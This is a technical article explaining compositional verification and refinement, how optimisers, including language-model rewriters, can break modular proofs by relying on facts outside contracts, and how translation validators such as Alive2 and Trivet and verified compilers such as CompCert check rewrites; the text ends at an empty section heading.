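# How compositional verification breaks when AI optimises across abstraction boundaries

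## Verifying a system module by module, and what optimisation changes

Compositional verification is a method for proving that a large computing system behaves correctly. Engineers split the system into modules, parts they build and check separately, such as functions, libraries or circuit blocks. They prove that each module meets a contract, which states what the module assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. They then use those proofs to derive a guarantee about the whole system.

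Optimisation can undermine this method. An optimiser is any program or AI system that rewrites a design to make it faster, smaller or cheaper, and it can often save work by using a fact about a neighbouring module that the contract leaves out. The result may run correctly for years, but the proofs no longer cover it because they rely only on the contracts. Compiler engineers have long dealt with this problem, and AI systems that rewrite code and circuits now make it larger.

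The main reason to verify a system in parts is that the proofs are smaller. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport give a small example in *Decomposing Specifications of Concurrent Systems*. Two processes run side by side, one updating a number *a* and the other a number *b*. To prove that the detailed version of the process for *a* meets its specification, they need only one fact about the other process, that *b* does not change while *a* is greater than *b*. In a more complicated system, such a fact would still be much simpler than the other process's full description, which a proof of the whole system would have to include. Ahmed's lecture slides, *Compositional Compiler Verification & Secure Compilation*, add practical reasons. Most changes to a program touch a tiny fraction of its modules, and programs in nearly every high-level language link against libraries written in lower-level ones, so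 compiling a program as a single unit wastes effort and does not fit how people build software.

### Specifications, behaviours and refinement

A specification is a precise statement of which behaviours a system may show. It needs a prior decision about what counts as behaviour. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, describes CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and settles the matter this way: the observable behaviour of a program is its sequence of inputs and outputs, together with how the run ends. A run can terminate, continue for ever, or "go wrong" by executing an operation to which the language assigns no meaning. Write Beh(P) for the set of all behaviours that program P can show. A new version, the target, refines the original, the source, when

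Beh(target) ⊆ Beh(source)

so the target shows only behaviours that the source allowed.

The relation is a subset and not an equality because languages leave choices open. The C standard permits several orders for evaluating the parts of an expression, and a compiler picks one, so the compiled program has fewer behaviours than the source. Even the subset relation is too strict for some optimisations. If a program divides by a number that might be zero and never uses the result, deleting the division improves the program. But the compiled program then no longer goes wrong on an input that would make the source go wrong, and this is a new behaviour. Leroy therefore requires refinement only for source programs that cannot go wrong. *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT* (2022) states CompCert's theorem in a similarly relaxed form, in which every observable behaviour of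 the compiled code is a possible behaviour of the source or an improvement on one.

Refinement is stricter than meeting a specification. Suppose the specification is "print a prime number", the source program prints 7 and the compiled program prints 11. The compiled program meets the specification, but refinement fails. Leroy notes that checking only the specification would give an optimiser more freedom. However, correctness would then depend on what the particular application requires, and a change in those requirements could force someone to redo the proof.

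The same relation connects layers, which are descriptions of one system at different levels, such as source code, machine instructions, logic gates or voltages. The line between two modules or two layers is an abstraction boundary, and each side may rely only on what the contract specifies about the other.

For contracts, refinement has to treat assumptions and guarantees differently. Write a contract as a pair (A, G), with A the assumption and G the guarantee. In the definition that *ScenicProver* (2025), a verification framework for systems with learned components, takes over from earlier work, contract (A₁, G₁) refines contract (A₂, G₂) when every execution satisfies

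A₂ ⇒ A₁  and  (A₁ ⇒ G₁) ⇒ (A₂ ⇒ G₂).

A replacement module may assume no more than the original did, and it must guarantee at least as much as the original wherever the original's assumption holds.

### How the proofs combine

Two rules combine separate proofs about modules into a proof about the whole system. In these rules, L₁ ≤ L₂ means that L₁ refines L₂, and ⊕ joins modules so that they can call one another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) give the rules in *Fully Composable and Adequate Verified Compilation with Direct Refinements between Open Modules* as follows.

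- Chaining: if L₁ ≤ L₂ and L₂ ≤ L₃, then L₁ ≤ L₃.
- Joining: if L₁ ≤ L₁′ and L₂ ≤ L₂′, then L₁ ⊕ L₂ ≤ L₁′ ⊕ L₂′.

Chaining lets a compiler be verified in stages. CompCert's back-end passes through six intermediate languages on the way to assembly code, and Leroy proves each stage correct separately. Every intermediate language needs an exact meaning, and the proofs on either side of it must use the same one. Otherwise the L₂ at the end of one proof is a different object from the L₂ at the start of the next, and the proofs don't chain.

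A subtler side condition on joining modules is that each module's assumptions must follow from what the other modules guarantee. Abadi and Lamport formulate this in *Composing Specifications* as a Composition Principle. Suppose each module guarantees Mᵢ under an assumption Eᵢ about its surroundings. If the Mᵢ together imply the system's guarantee M, and every Eᵢ follows from the Mᵢ together with an assumption E about the outside world, then the system guarantees M under E. They point out that this is circular, since each guarantee depends on assumptions that depend on the guarantees, and that the principle is not always valid. For example, if two modules each guarantee to send a message eventually provided the other does, both can stay silent for ever without violating their guarantees.

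*A Logical View of Composition* states the principle for two modules and gives the usual repair. Under some additional hypotheses, the reasoning is sound for safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A violation of a safety property occurs at a definite step, so the proof can proceed step by step. In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport build this into the contract by requiring the guarantee to remain true at least one step longer than the assumption. Every guarantee then holds at the first step. If all the guarantees have held up to step *n*, so have all the assumptions, so all the guarantees hold at step *n* + 1.

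In the example of the two numbers, Abadi and Lamport derive the fact about *b* from the specifications of the two processes, not from their detailed versions. This matters for optimisation because anyone can then rewrite the details of one process without redoing the proof of the other.

Zhang and colleagues give a short example that uses the rules together. A compiler translates a C module into assembly code through two intermediate representations, the internal languages in which it does most of its optimising. The assembly code is then linked with a library handwritten in assembly.

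1. Prove that each compiler stage refines the one before, and that the library meets its specification.
2. Chain the stages, so that the compiled module refines the C module.
3. Join this result to the proof about the library.
4. Show that the program the linker actually produces refines the joined meanings, and chain once more.

Step 4 depends on a property they call adequacy: the meaning of the combined code must match the result of combining the two pieces' meanings. They describe proving both adequacy and full composability for a realistic compiler as surprisingly difficult.

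### A function that returns only even numbers

Suppose a function `pick` has the contract "returns a number from 0 to 9". Its present body happens to return only even numbers. A caller in another module does this:

```
n = pick()
if n is odd:  print "odd"
else:         print "even"
```

An optimiser reads the body of `pick`, finds that *n* is never odd, and deletes the first branch. The new caller always prints "even". It is smaller and faster, and it is correct for the system as it stands, because Beh(new caller ⊕ pick) equals Beh(old caller ⊕ pick). Any test of the complete program will pass, and a proof that the complete program is unchanged will succeed.

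Months later someone replaces the body of `pick` with one that can return 7. The new body meets the contract, and its author can prove it. The caller hasn't changed, but the system now prints "even" for 7.

The error entered when the branch disappeared. The joining rule requires the new caller to refine the old one on its own, for every number that the contract of `pick` allows, and without the branch it no longer did. The old caller assumed "*n* is between 0 and 9", and the new one assumes "*n* is even". Contract refinement requires the old assumption to imply the new one, which it does not. The person who replaced the body did everything the method requires, so a review of that change alone would find nothing wrong.

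A similar example occurs in LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler framework. *"Unusual" linkage inhibits interprocedural constant propagation?* (Alex P., 2020) shows a function that returns 123 and a caller that returns the function's result. LLVM writes 123 directly into the caller. It does not do this when the function is labelled as one that the linker may replace with an equivalent copy.

In April 2016, *Don't IPO over functions that can be de-refined* (Das, 2016) changed LLVM so that it no longer draws such conclusions across a replaceable function. ("IPO" is interprocedural optimisation, which uses facts about one function while compiling another.) The danger exists even when every copy of the function comes from the same source text. For example, a function might divide 5 by a number in memory and discard the answer. The compiler deletes the useless division, which leaves an empty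 body. It could then infer that the function never reads memory, and so delete the caller's instruction that stored a nonzero number at that location before the call. If the linker then picks a copy that still contains the division, the program divides by whatever was already there, which may be zero.

There is some evidence that this happens in practice, but not much. In the mailing-list thread *Possible soundness issue with available_externally*, Das (2016) built a program that crashed under one link order but not under another. Every file had the same high optimisation setting, and the program was well defined as far as Das could tell. Das then got the same result with GCC, the other main open-source C compiler. Two days before posting the crash, Das had written that there were no known bug reports and that the problem might be purely theoretical, although Das's team had encountered one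 instance in its own virtual machine. Ayers (2016), replying in the same thread, recalled actual bug reports from another compiler, Phoenix. Its linker chose between copies partly by file path, so linking the same program in different directories gave different binaries, some of which crashed.

LLVM still allows one strong optimisation across these boundaries. It may copy the visible body into the caller, because that body is a correct implementation, though, as a comment in LLVM's *GlobalValue.h* puts it, "it just isn't the *only* correct implementation". Similarly, if the even-number caller had its own copy of the even-only body, it could safely drop the odd branch, since later replacements of `pick` would not affect that copy. A caller can safely rely on a fact about another module's body if it has its own copy of that body. Alternatively, the fact can be written into the contract, but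 then `pick` could not be changed later to return odd numbers.

### How optimisation defeats a modular proof

Proofs can stop applying to an optimised system for several reasons, such as the system's reliance on a fact that no specification guarantees. The proofs fail at a different point in each case, and a check that catches one problem can miss another.

- The optimiser relies on a fact that the contract does not guarantee. A premise of the joining rule is then false, and the fault usually shows only after someone changes a different module. Checking the finished system again after every change would catch it, at the cost of the modularity.

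- The optimiser keeps the contract and loses a property that the contract never mentioned. Here every premise is true and so is the conclusion, which is simply narrower than people wanted. Leroy's definition of behaviour leaves out elapsed time, and CompCert's memory model assumes unlimited memory, so a rewrite could double a program's running time or memory use and still refine the source. Secrets can escape the same way through a side channel such as timing.

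- Two tools or two modules read the contract differently. Hoflehner (2016), also in that thread, quotes a case from James Y Knight about functions in shared libraries, which another library can replace when the program loads. GCC refused to use any information about such a function's body. Clang, LLVM's C compiler, assumed that nobody would replace it, or that nobody would care. A programmer who does replace the function can get a working program from GCC and a broken one from Clang, and each compiler is consistent with its own reading.

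- The check is weaker than the contract. A contract usually covers every permitted input, and a test covers a few. Tschand, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI for Systems*, warn of this for GPU kernels, the programs that run in parallel on graphics processors: one that passes a single test case may fail on inputs of another shape or give subtly wrong numbers. In such a case nobody has proved the premise that the rules need.

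- The effect lies below every model in the proof. Proofs about instructions or logic gates treat bits as exact, while the hardware works with currents and heat. A rewrite can be flawless at every layer that the proof describes and still change what the chip physically does.

### What an AI optimiser adds

None of this requires AI, since Das's crash came from ordinary compilers. But conventional compilers have the advantage of applying a fixed set of rewrites, each with known conditions. Once engineers understood the fault in LLVM, they could go through the list, find the passes that relied on facts inferred from replaceable functions, and change them.

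An AI optimiser may not work from a fixed list of transformations. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 159 studies on language models in compilation, distinguishes models that act as selectors from those that act as translators. A selector chooses among transformations the compiler already offers, so its output is valid whenever its choice is, but it cannot find an optimisation that isn't already encoded. A translator rewrites the code directly, which lets it search a far wider space but means that every output needs separate validation. The optimisations it finds also tend to cross boundaries. Tschand and colleagues, whose survey covers more than 275 papers from software to chip layout, write that generative AI "consistently breaks layer boundaries" while feedback signals and contracts usually remain local.

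Selecting code by measured speed also favours versions that depend on hidden facts. In a typical loop, including those in which agents write GPU code, the system compiles, tests and times each candidate, then keeps the fastest one that passes. Given the even-number caller, the loop would keep the version without the odd branch, which runs faster and passes every test because the current body of `pick` never returns an odd number. To rule out that version, someone would have to test the caller against other bodies of `pick` that meet the contract, or require a proof that relies on the contract alone.

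Gwern's essay *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* describes how human hackers do something similar, ignoring the objects that a system appears to consist of and working with the parts underneath. One hotel thief, for example, got around a well-guarded door by cutting through the closet wall of the next suite. Gwern suggests that search processes without any theory of the system, such as constraint solvers and evolutionary algorithms, are good at finding such routes because they cannot be misled by abstractions they do not understand. The essay argues by analogy and offers no measurements. Its description also does not quite fit language models, which pick up many human abstractions from the code they learn from. However, a loop that rewards only speed and passed tests can still lead them to bypass those abstractions.

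## Translation validation: checking each optimised program against its source

Checking each output of an optimiser separately is an older idea than language models. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed in *Translation Validation* (1998) leaving the compiler unverified and automatically checking after each run that the target program refines the source. They did so because even a minor change to a verified compiler forces someone to redo the proof, which discourages people from improving the compiler. A check that looks only at the input and the output does not depend on how the compiler works, so it suits a neural network as well as a hand-written pass.

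Pnueli and colleagues designed an analyser that reads both programs and produces either a detailed proof or a counterexample in which the compiled code behaves differently from the source. A much simpler program then checks the proof. They wanted this checker to be almost "verifiable by inspection", because an error in the large analyser does little harm if the small checker catches it.

### Matching two programs point by point

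Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, applied the idea to GCC by comparing each program before and after every compiler pass. The comparison uses a simulation relation, which lists matching points in the two versions and the equations between their variables that must hold whenever execution reaches those points.

One of Necula's examples is a loop that stores *g·i* + 3 in element *i* of an array. The optimised loop avoids the multiplication by keeping a running value *r* and adding *g* to it each time round. At the top of the loop, the relation requires

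g·i + 3 = r.

Suppose *r* = *g*·*i* + 3 at the start of one iteration. At the start of the next, the source has *i* + 1 and the target has *r* + *g*. Since *g*·(*i* + 1) + 3 = (*g*·*i* + 3) + *g* = *r* + *g*, the equation still holds, so by induction it holds at the start of every iteration.

The argument depends on *g* staying the same while the loop writes to memory. GCC and Necula's validator both assume that a write to the array cannot change *g*. Necula notes that this assumption could be false, because nothing checks *i* against the bounds of the array. So the validator can detect when GCC departs from its own interpretation of C, but it can't check whether that interpretation is correct.

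Necula's prototype handled GCC's own source code and the Linux kernel, and made compilation four times slower. Program equivalence is undecidable in general, so no validator can settle every case. Necula's prototype reported the cases it could not settle as errors. False alarms were rare for most optimisations, but for some they affected about 10% of the compiled functions.

### How Alive2 checks a rewrite

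LLVM's developers now use a validator called Alive2, which Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) designed to avoid false alarms, even if that means missing some bugs. It works on LLVM's intermediate representation and requires no change to the compiler.

1. Alive2 takes two versions of a function, the source and the target.
2. It unrolls every loop a fixed number of times, which leaves two functions without loops.
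3. It turns each function into logical formulas that give the returned value, the final contents of memory and whether the function has executed an undefined operation, for every possible input.
4. It asks a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, for an input on which the target fails to refine the source.
5. If the solver finds one, Alive2 prints it as a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the rewrite is correct up to the unrolling bound. If the solver runs out of time or memory, there is no verdict.

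For functions that make no arbitrary choices, the condition is

for every valid input x:  src(x) ⊒ tgt(x).

The symbol ⊒ means that the target's result is the same as the source's or better defined. Some LLVM operations can produce a meaningless result called poison, for example when an addition marked as non-overflowing overflows. The target may replace poison with any value, but it may not introduce poison where the source had a proper value. When the functions do make arbitrary choices, Alive2 applies the subset rule from the previous section and counts a better-defined result as a match.

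A small rewrite shows the method at work. Take 8-bit signed numbers, which run from −128 to 127.

```
source:  y = x * 2      (overflow gives poison)
         return y / 2

target:  return x
```

The multiplication overflows when *x* is below −64 or above 63. On those inputs the source returns poison, so the target may return anything. The solver searches the other 128 inputs for an *x* with (2x)/2 ≠ x. None exists, because doubling and then halving *x* without overflow gives back *x*, so the rewrite is valid.

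Without the promise about overflow, the multiplication wraps round. The source then has a proper result on all 256 inputs, and the target must match every one. For *x* = 64, doubling gives 128, which wraps to −128, and halving that gives −64. The target returns 64, so the rewrite is invalid. A test that used only small numbers would still pass.

### The bugs Alive2 found in LLVM

LLVM's test suite has about 36,000 functions that exercise transformations of the intermediate representation. These tests compare the compiler's output with expected text and seldom fail. When Lopes and colleagues used Alive2 to check refinement instead, they found 121 violations. Fifteen of these came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests that LLVM's developers had designed to fail, and some of the others were already known. They reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which had fixes by the time the paper appeared.

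In one bug, LLVM optimised a sum of four 8-bit numbers, a + b + c + d, in which each addition was marked as never overflowing. It rearranged the sum as (a + c) + (b + d), so that one vector instruction could do the first two additions together, and it kept the marking on the new additions. If a and c are 100 and b and d are −100, the original running totals are 0, 100 and 0, but the rearranged version computes 100 + 100, which overflows and makes the result poison. The fix was to remove the marking from the new additions.

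Lopes and colleagues tested Alive2 on 36 randomly chosen bug reports by other people, and it caught 29 of the bugs. Five of the seven misses came from a simplification in its model of memory, one involved an infinite loop, and one would have needed a loop to run about 65,000 times. Alive2's proofs also depend on the Z3 solver, in which the team found six soundness bugs, as well as crashes, while building the tool. The team or Z3's developers have since fixed all but one of the Z3 bugs they found.

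### Where Alive2 gives no answer

Lopes and colleagues also ran Alive2 while compiling five real programs, including gzip and the database SQLite. The optimiser changed about 24,000 functions in ways that Alive2 could attempt to check. Alive2 proved 22% of the changes correct and refuted 84, or 0.3%. For another 24%, the solver ran out of time or memory, and just over half involved LLVM features that Alive2 did not yet support.

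Raising the solver's time limit from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5%. Unrolling loops further makes the formulas larger, and on the test suite the number of functions proved correct fell as the unrolling bound rose. Some optimisations still need a high bound. If one pass of a vectorised loop does the work of 32 passes of the original, checking two passes of the new loop requires 64 passes of the old one.

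Each proof also covers only one bit width, so 32-bit numbers need a separate check, which is usually harder than the 8-bit one above.

Alive2 compares one function at a time and supports only optimisations within a function. Lopes and colleagues show that, for these optimisations, checking each function separately is enough to cover the whole program. Each check assumes that the functions it calls give refined outputs for refined inputs, and shows that its own function does too. This is the joining rule from the previous section with a very weak assumption about other modules, namely that a call to an unknown function may return any value and change memory in any way.

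Because of that weak assumption, Alive2 should reject the rewrite when it compares the old caller of `pick` with the version without the odd branch, since `pick` could return an odd number. The rejection is correct if someone may replace `pick` later. If nobody ever will, it is a false alarm, and Alive2's README warns of spurious counterexamples from optimisations between functions. So the restriction that prevents Alive2 from validating these optimisations also protects the modular proof.

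The protection has a gap because Alive2 treats annotations in the source LLVM code, such as a mark that an argument is never null, as preconditions. If an earlier pass had wrongly inferred an annotation from a replaceable function, as in the LLVM fault that Das corrected, a later check would presumably accept any optimisation that relied on it.

### Trivet: a language model writes the proof and Lean checks it

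The automatic solver handles only fixed widths and bounded loops. A proof assistant such as Lean can state a theorem about every width or any number of iterations, but somebody has to write the proof. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Trivet, a system from September 2026 that uses a language model to write it.

Trivet first uses an ordinary program to turn the source and target into a Lean theorem with a partial proof. The partial proof splits the problem into cases and settles the routine ones, such as those where the source has already executed an undefined operation. It leaves gaps for proofs that the two results agree or that the target introduces no new undefined behaviour. GPT-5.5 fills these gaps, using Lean's error messages to correct its attempts. In parallel, the model proposes counterexamples with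 specific widths and inputs, and Trivet turns each into a proof that refinement fails, which Lean then checks.

In either case, the verdict counts only if Lean's kernel, the small program that checks finished proofs, accepts it. Trivet also rejects a refinement proof if the model has altered the theorem, left a gap or added an axiom. A mistake by the model therefore wastes time but can't produce a false verdict, as long as the description of LLVM in Lean is correct.

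Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 74 valid and 74 invalid transformations. It proved all the valid ones and refuted 73 of the invalid ones. Half of the 148 transformations had symbolic widths, so a single proof covers every permitted width. Alive2 cannot prove a transformation for all widths at once. On loop-free transformations with fixed widths, Trivet proved all 30 valid cases and refuted all 30 invalid ones, while Alive2 proved 20 and refuted 29.

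These figures overstate how often Alive2 fails on ordinary rewrites. Liao and colleagues chose half of the fixed-width cases because Alive2 settles them within ten seconds, and the other half because Alive2 finds them hard. On the 15 easy valid cases, Alive2 took under a second each, while Trivet's median was 463 seconds. Trivet is useful for the hard cases. For example, a person can quickly see that (*x* / *y*) · *y* is never greater than *x* for unsigned numbers. At 32 bits, Trivet took 339 seconds to check this, while Alive2 had no answer after two hours because its solver expands multiplication and division into large Boolean circuits.

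Without the partial proofs, the same model completed 26 fewer cases. On the loop-free proofs that succeeded with or without them, the partial proofs cut the average cost from $13.23 to $1.47.

Trivet handles only one form of loop, in which a single block of instructions repeats and the target has no loop at all. In one example, the source divides *n* by *a* and then counts how many times it can subtract *b* from the result. The target simply divides *n* by *a·b*. Write *x* for the amount remaining and *q* for the count so far. The model has to find a statement that stays true throughout the loop:

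q + ⌊x / b⌋ = ⌊n / (a·b)⌋.

Each subtraction raises *q* by one and lowers ⌊x / b⌋ by one, so *q* + ⌊x / b⌋ does not change. When *x* falls below *b*, ⌊x / b⌋ is zero and *q* equals the target's answer. The proof holds for any number of iterations, whereas Alive2 would have checked only those up to its bound.

In the one case Trivet failed to settle, the optimised program computes *x · n* instead of using a loop to add *x* to a total *n* times. If *n* is 0 and *x* is poison, the loop never uses *x* and returns 0, but the multiplication returns poison. GPT-5.5 used up its attempts without finding this counterexample. Alive2 might well have found it, since even a short unrolling includes the case of no iterations, but Liao and colleagues did not run Alive2 on the loops. Trivet also does not yet cover memory or floating-point operations, so it could not check the array loops that language models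 have been asked to speed up.

### Letting a validator decide which AI rewrites to keep

A compiler can run a validator on code that a language model has rewritten, accepting the new code if the validator proves that it refines the original and keeping the original otherwise. Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-VeriOpt* that nobody then has to trust the model. However, a model whose rewrites rarely pass will improve little code.

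In *LLM-Vectorizer*, Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to vectorise 149 loops from a standard benchmark, so that one instruction would process eight array elements. For 125 of the loops, at least one of up to 100 attempts gave the same output as the original on random inputs. Alive2 then proved 26 of those 125 correct, refuted 17 and reached no verdict on 82.

Taneja and colleagues next made the problems easier for the solver. They unrolled the original loop before compiling it, which removed needless tests for the end of the loop, and for a few loops they checked one array element at a time. This settled 51 of the 82 undecided cases. The rewrite was correct in 31 of them and wrong in 20, so a timeout had been little guide to whether a rewrite was correct.

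| What Alive2 checked | Number | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM's own optimisations of five programs | about 24,000 | 5,364 | 84 | about 19,000 |
| GPT-4's loops that had passed tests | 125 | 26 | 17 | 82 |
| The same loops, with simplified problems | 125 | 57 | 37 | 31 |

The gate accepted rewrites of 57 of the 149 loops (38.2%). Of the 92 it rejected, 61 were wrong, including 24 that had already failed the tests, and 31 were undecided. With Alive2 alone, the gate would have rejected 123, two-thirds of them only because Alive2 reached no verdict. A better model would reduce the number of wrong rewrites, while a better validator, or rewrites that are easier to check, would reduce the number left undecided.

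The table also shows why the gate has to reject undecided rewrites from a model. Among the cases Alive2 settled, under 2% of LLVM's own optimisations were wrong, compared with 39% of GPT-4's loops. The tasks differ, and GPT-4 is now an old model, so the gap may be much smaller today, but letting unchecked code through would be reckless with an error rate anywhere near that. Replacing the missing proof with a model's opinion looks risky too. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called T-LLM, which pairs a bounded checker with a language model as judge and has a false-acceptance rate of 33.8%.

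Even for the 57 proofs, Taneja and colleagues had Alive2 assume that different arrays never overlap and that the number of iterations is a multiple of the vector width. The original function doesn't need either condition to hold. One of their sample rewrites adds 1 to each element of an array, eight at a time, with no code for leftover elements. If the array has nine elements, the new loop writes seven elements past the end. Because the new function assumes more than the old one, it is a safe replacement only if every caller meets the extra assumptions or someone writes them into the contract.

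*VecTrans* (2025) divides the work more cautiously. The language model rewrites the source loop into a form that the compiler can vectorise, for example by splitting it in two at the element that causes a dependency. The compiler then does the vectorising, and formal verification is done on the intermediate representation.

LLM-VeriOpt uses the validator to train the model as well as to check its output. Fang and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen-3B, a higher reward when Alive2 proved its rewrite correct, and taught it to learn from Alive2's error messages. The share of outputs that were both new and proved correct rose from under 20% to 90%. The resulting code ran 2.30 times as fast as unoptimised code, close to the 2.39 times achieved by LLVM's hand-written pass for the same job, and it beat that pass in 20% of cases.

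The 90% is not directly comparable with LLM-Vectorizer's 38.2%, because it was measured on small local simplifications, which Alive2 handles far better than loops. The training also gives credit for correctness only when Alive2 can prove a rewrite correct, so the model probably learns to avoid correct rewrites that Alive2 cannot prove, along with the wrong ones.

Code that passes translation validation can still be slow. In *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, Singh, Feng and Saha (2026) trained a model to delay computing a function's arguments until something needs them, and sent rejected rewrites back to the model with Alive2's diagnosis. They observed no change in any program's meaning. But about 76% of the benchmarks ran slower than the versions produced by the hand-written optimiser that had supplied the training examples, and only 9.8% ran about as fast or faster. Delaying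 an argument also involves both the caller and the function it calls, so it is unclear how much of each rewrite can be validated by checking one function at a time.

Undecided cases are enough of a problem that some researchers want to supplement the solver with other methods. *Compiler-Runtime Co-operative Chain of Verification for LLM-Based Code Optimization* (2026) attributes lost optimisations to the "limited and unreliable verification coverage" of symbolic tools, and proposes sharing verification between the compiler and the runtime.

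Developers can also use the model to discover rules instead of having it rewrite each program. LPO, which Liao and colleagues mention among related systems, uses a language model to find short rewrites that LLVM misses, and formally verifies them. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) describes a follow-up system that generalises such rewrites into reusable rules, a task that can be too hard even for LLVM's own maintainers. The paper reports success on 38 of 41 integer rewrites, 12 of 16 floating-point ones and 4 of 5 involving memory, all from real LLVM issue reports. An earlier tool without a language model generalised 12 of the 41 integer rewrites. If developers can prove such a rule for every case it covers, they can add it to the compiler, which can then apply it without a new proof each time.

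## Verified compilers and optimisation across module boundaries

A verified compiler applies the idea of proving a rule once to the whole compiler rather than to single rewrites. A machine-checked proof shows that the compiler's output refines its input for every program it accepts, so it depends much less on solvers that may time out. But it can make only the improvements that someone has proved in advance, which, as Ye and colleagues note, limits its gains.

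Leroy's CompCert is the best-known verified compiler. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CompCert's first verified version contained 42,000 lines of Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, and took about three person-years over five years. CompCert now has industrial users. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes nuclear safety systems whose engineers compile the C code with CompCert and strictly avoid any extension that lacks a proof.

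### What CompCert proves, and how

CompCert's theorem guarantees that the assembly program refines the C program, as long as the C program cannot go wrong. The guarantee covers compilation from the parsed and type-checked C program to a data structure that represents the assembly code. It does not cover parsing, printing the assembly text, assembling or linking. It also does not cover running time, so code written to take constant time may not do so after compilation.

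The proof for each compiler pass usually works by simulation. Kang, Kim and colleagues, in *Lightweight Verification of Separate Compilation*, explain the method for constant propagation, which replaces a variable by a number when the compiler can work out its value. Their example amounts to this:

```
s = 0              (s is in memory)
x = 0              (x is in a register)
y = g(&s, x)       (g is in another module)
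if s > 0:
    if x > 0: return c
    else:     return y
return c           (c is a global constant, 0)
```

*x* is always 0 at that point, so the pass deletes the test of *x* and turns the last line into `return 0`. It keeps the test of *s* because `g` received the address of *s* and may have changed it. The proof that such changes are always correct has five steps.

1. Analyse the source. For each point in a function, the analysis computes which variables must hold a known constant there.
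2. Define when a state of the running source matches a state of the running target. Both must be at the same position in the code with matching stacks of unfinished calls. The target's registers and memory must hold the same values as the source's, or better-defined ones. The source's actual values must also agree with the analysis.
3. Show that the two programs start in matching states.
4. Show that matching survives every step. Whenever the source executes an instruction, the target must be able to execute its own, produce the same visible event and reach a state that matches the source's new one.
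5. Conclude by induction that the two runs match for as long as the source runs.

Most of the proof is in step 4, which has only a few cases. If the pass left the instruction unchanged, both programs do the same thing. If it replaced a variable with a constant, the analysis guarantees that the variable holds that constant. If it replaced a test with a jump, the analysis guarantees which way the test would have gone. In the example, the source tests *x*, which is 0, and goes to `return y`, while the target goes there directly.

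This argument shows that the target can do whatever the source does, but the theorem requires that the target do nothing else. CompCert chains the simulations for all its passes and then reverses the result. It can do this because its assembly language is deterministic, so the target has only one possible run once the outside world's responses are fixed.

Necula's validator had to find a relation like the one in step 2 for every function it checked. CompCert's developers instead define the relation once for each pass and prove that it works for all programs.

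### Why the original theorem covered only whole programs

CompCert could always compile files separately, but Kang and colleagues point out that its original theorem covered only a complete program in a single file. The simulation relates complete states of complete programs. If another module supplies `g`, the proof of step 4 needs an assumption about what `g` may do.

One difficulty is that an analysis may draw a conclusion from one file that another file contradicts. Another is that when a function runs out of registers, the compiler saves some of its local variables in stack slots that don't exist in the source program. Nothing in the source prevents `g` from overwriting these slots, so the proof has to assume that it doesn't.

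*Compositional CompCert* (Appel and colleagues, 2015) explains that an earlier attempt to extend CompCert made this assumption about outside functions but did not show that compiled functions satisfy it. Its proofs therefore could not be used when both the caller and the function it called had gone through the compiler. The attempt had not proved the side condition for joining modules, which is that what one module assumes must follow from what the others guarantee.

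The proofs for two CompCert passes may also rest on different assumptions about the same unseen function, as *CompCertM* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2020) describes. CompCert's passes use three relations between source memory and target memory. The simplest requires the two to be identical, and the most general lets the compiler move, merge or remove blocks. For a complete program, a proof with a simple relation also gives a proof with a general one. This does not hold for a single module, because a simpler relation gives stronger guarantees about the module but also requires stronger assumptions about the code outside it.

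### SepCompCert and the bugs it exposed

Kang and colleagues simplified the problem by assuming that the same compiler produces every module. Their version, SepCompCert, guarantees that if CompCert compiles files s₁ to sₙ separately into t₁ to tₙ, then

Beh(t₁ ∘ … ∘ tₙ) ⊆ Beh(s₁ ∘ … ∘ sₙ),

where ∘ links files essentially by concatenating them. Since every file goes through the same passes, the proof can treat one pass at a time, applied to all the files together.

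Extending CompCert's correctness proof to separately compiled files took almost no work for 13 of its 19 passes, because each of these passes handles a file without looking at the others. Optimising the files and then linking them gives the same result as linking them and then optimising, so the old theorem applies directly. The other six passes needed new arguments, mostly that an analysis is *monotone*, meaning that giving it less of the program can only make its conclusions more cautious. Such an analysis would never conclude that `pick` returns only even numbers merely because `pick`'s body is unavailable.

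CompCert 2.4's value analysis, which constant propagation and two other passes rely on, turned out not to be monotone. These two files expose the fault:

```
/* a.c */
int x;
extern int *const xptr;
int main() {
  x = 1;
  *xptr = 0;
  printf("%d\n", x + x);
}

/* b.c */
extern int x;
int *const xptr = &x;
```

`xptr` points to `x`, so the second assignment sets `x` to 0 and the program should print 0. `a.c` declares `xptr` as a constant pointer with no initial value, so CompCert assumed that it was uninitialised when compiling that file. It therefore treated `x` as unchanged by the write through the pointer and replaced `x + x` with 2. The assumption would be right if the program were a single file, so the original theorem was true even though the compiled program was wrong. CompCert 2.5 fixed the fault by ignoring `const` on variables that another file may define.

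The second bug involved an axiom, a statement assumed without proof. CompCert converts some floating-point numbers to 64-bit integers by calling a helper function from a library. The axiom was that the compiler had checked that the program did not define a function with the same name, but the compiler never did this check. Kang and colleagues wrote a program with its own helper that always returned 3, and converting 5.0 then gave 3. The C standard reserves such names, so CompCert was technically allowed to do this, but the axiom was false. CompCert's developers replaced it with a check that they had proved correct.

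The conversion to SepCompCert took less than two person-months and made the Coq development about 2% larger. Supporting files compiled with different optimisation passes added about another 1%. The proof for this extension treats one file as optimised and the others as unchanged. It needed few new ideas because every optimisation leaves some instructions alone, so the old proofs already covered unchanged code. SepCompCert does not cover handwritten assembly or the output of a different compiler.

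### What the other repairs assume about unseen code

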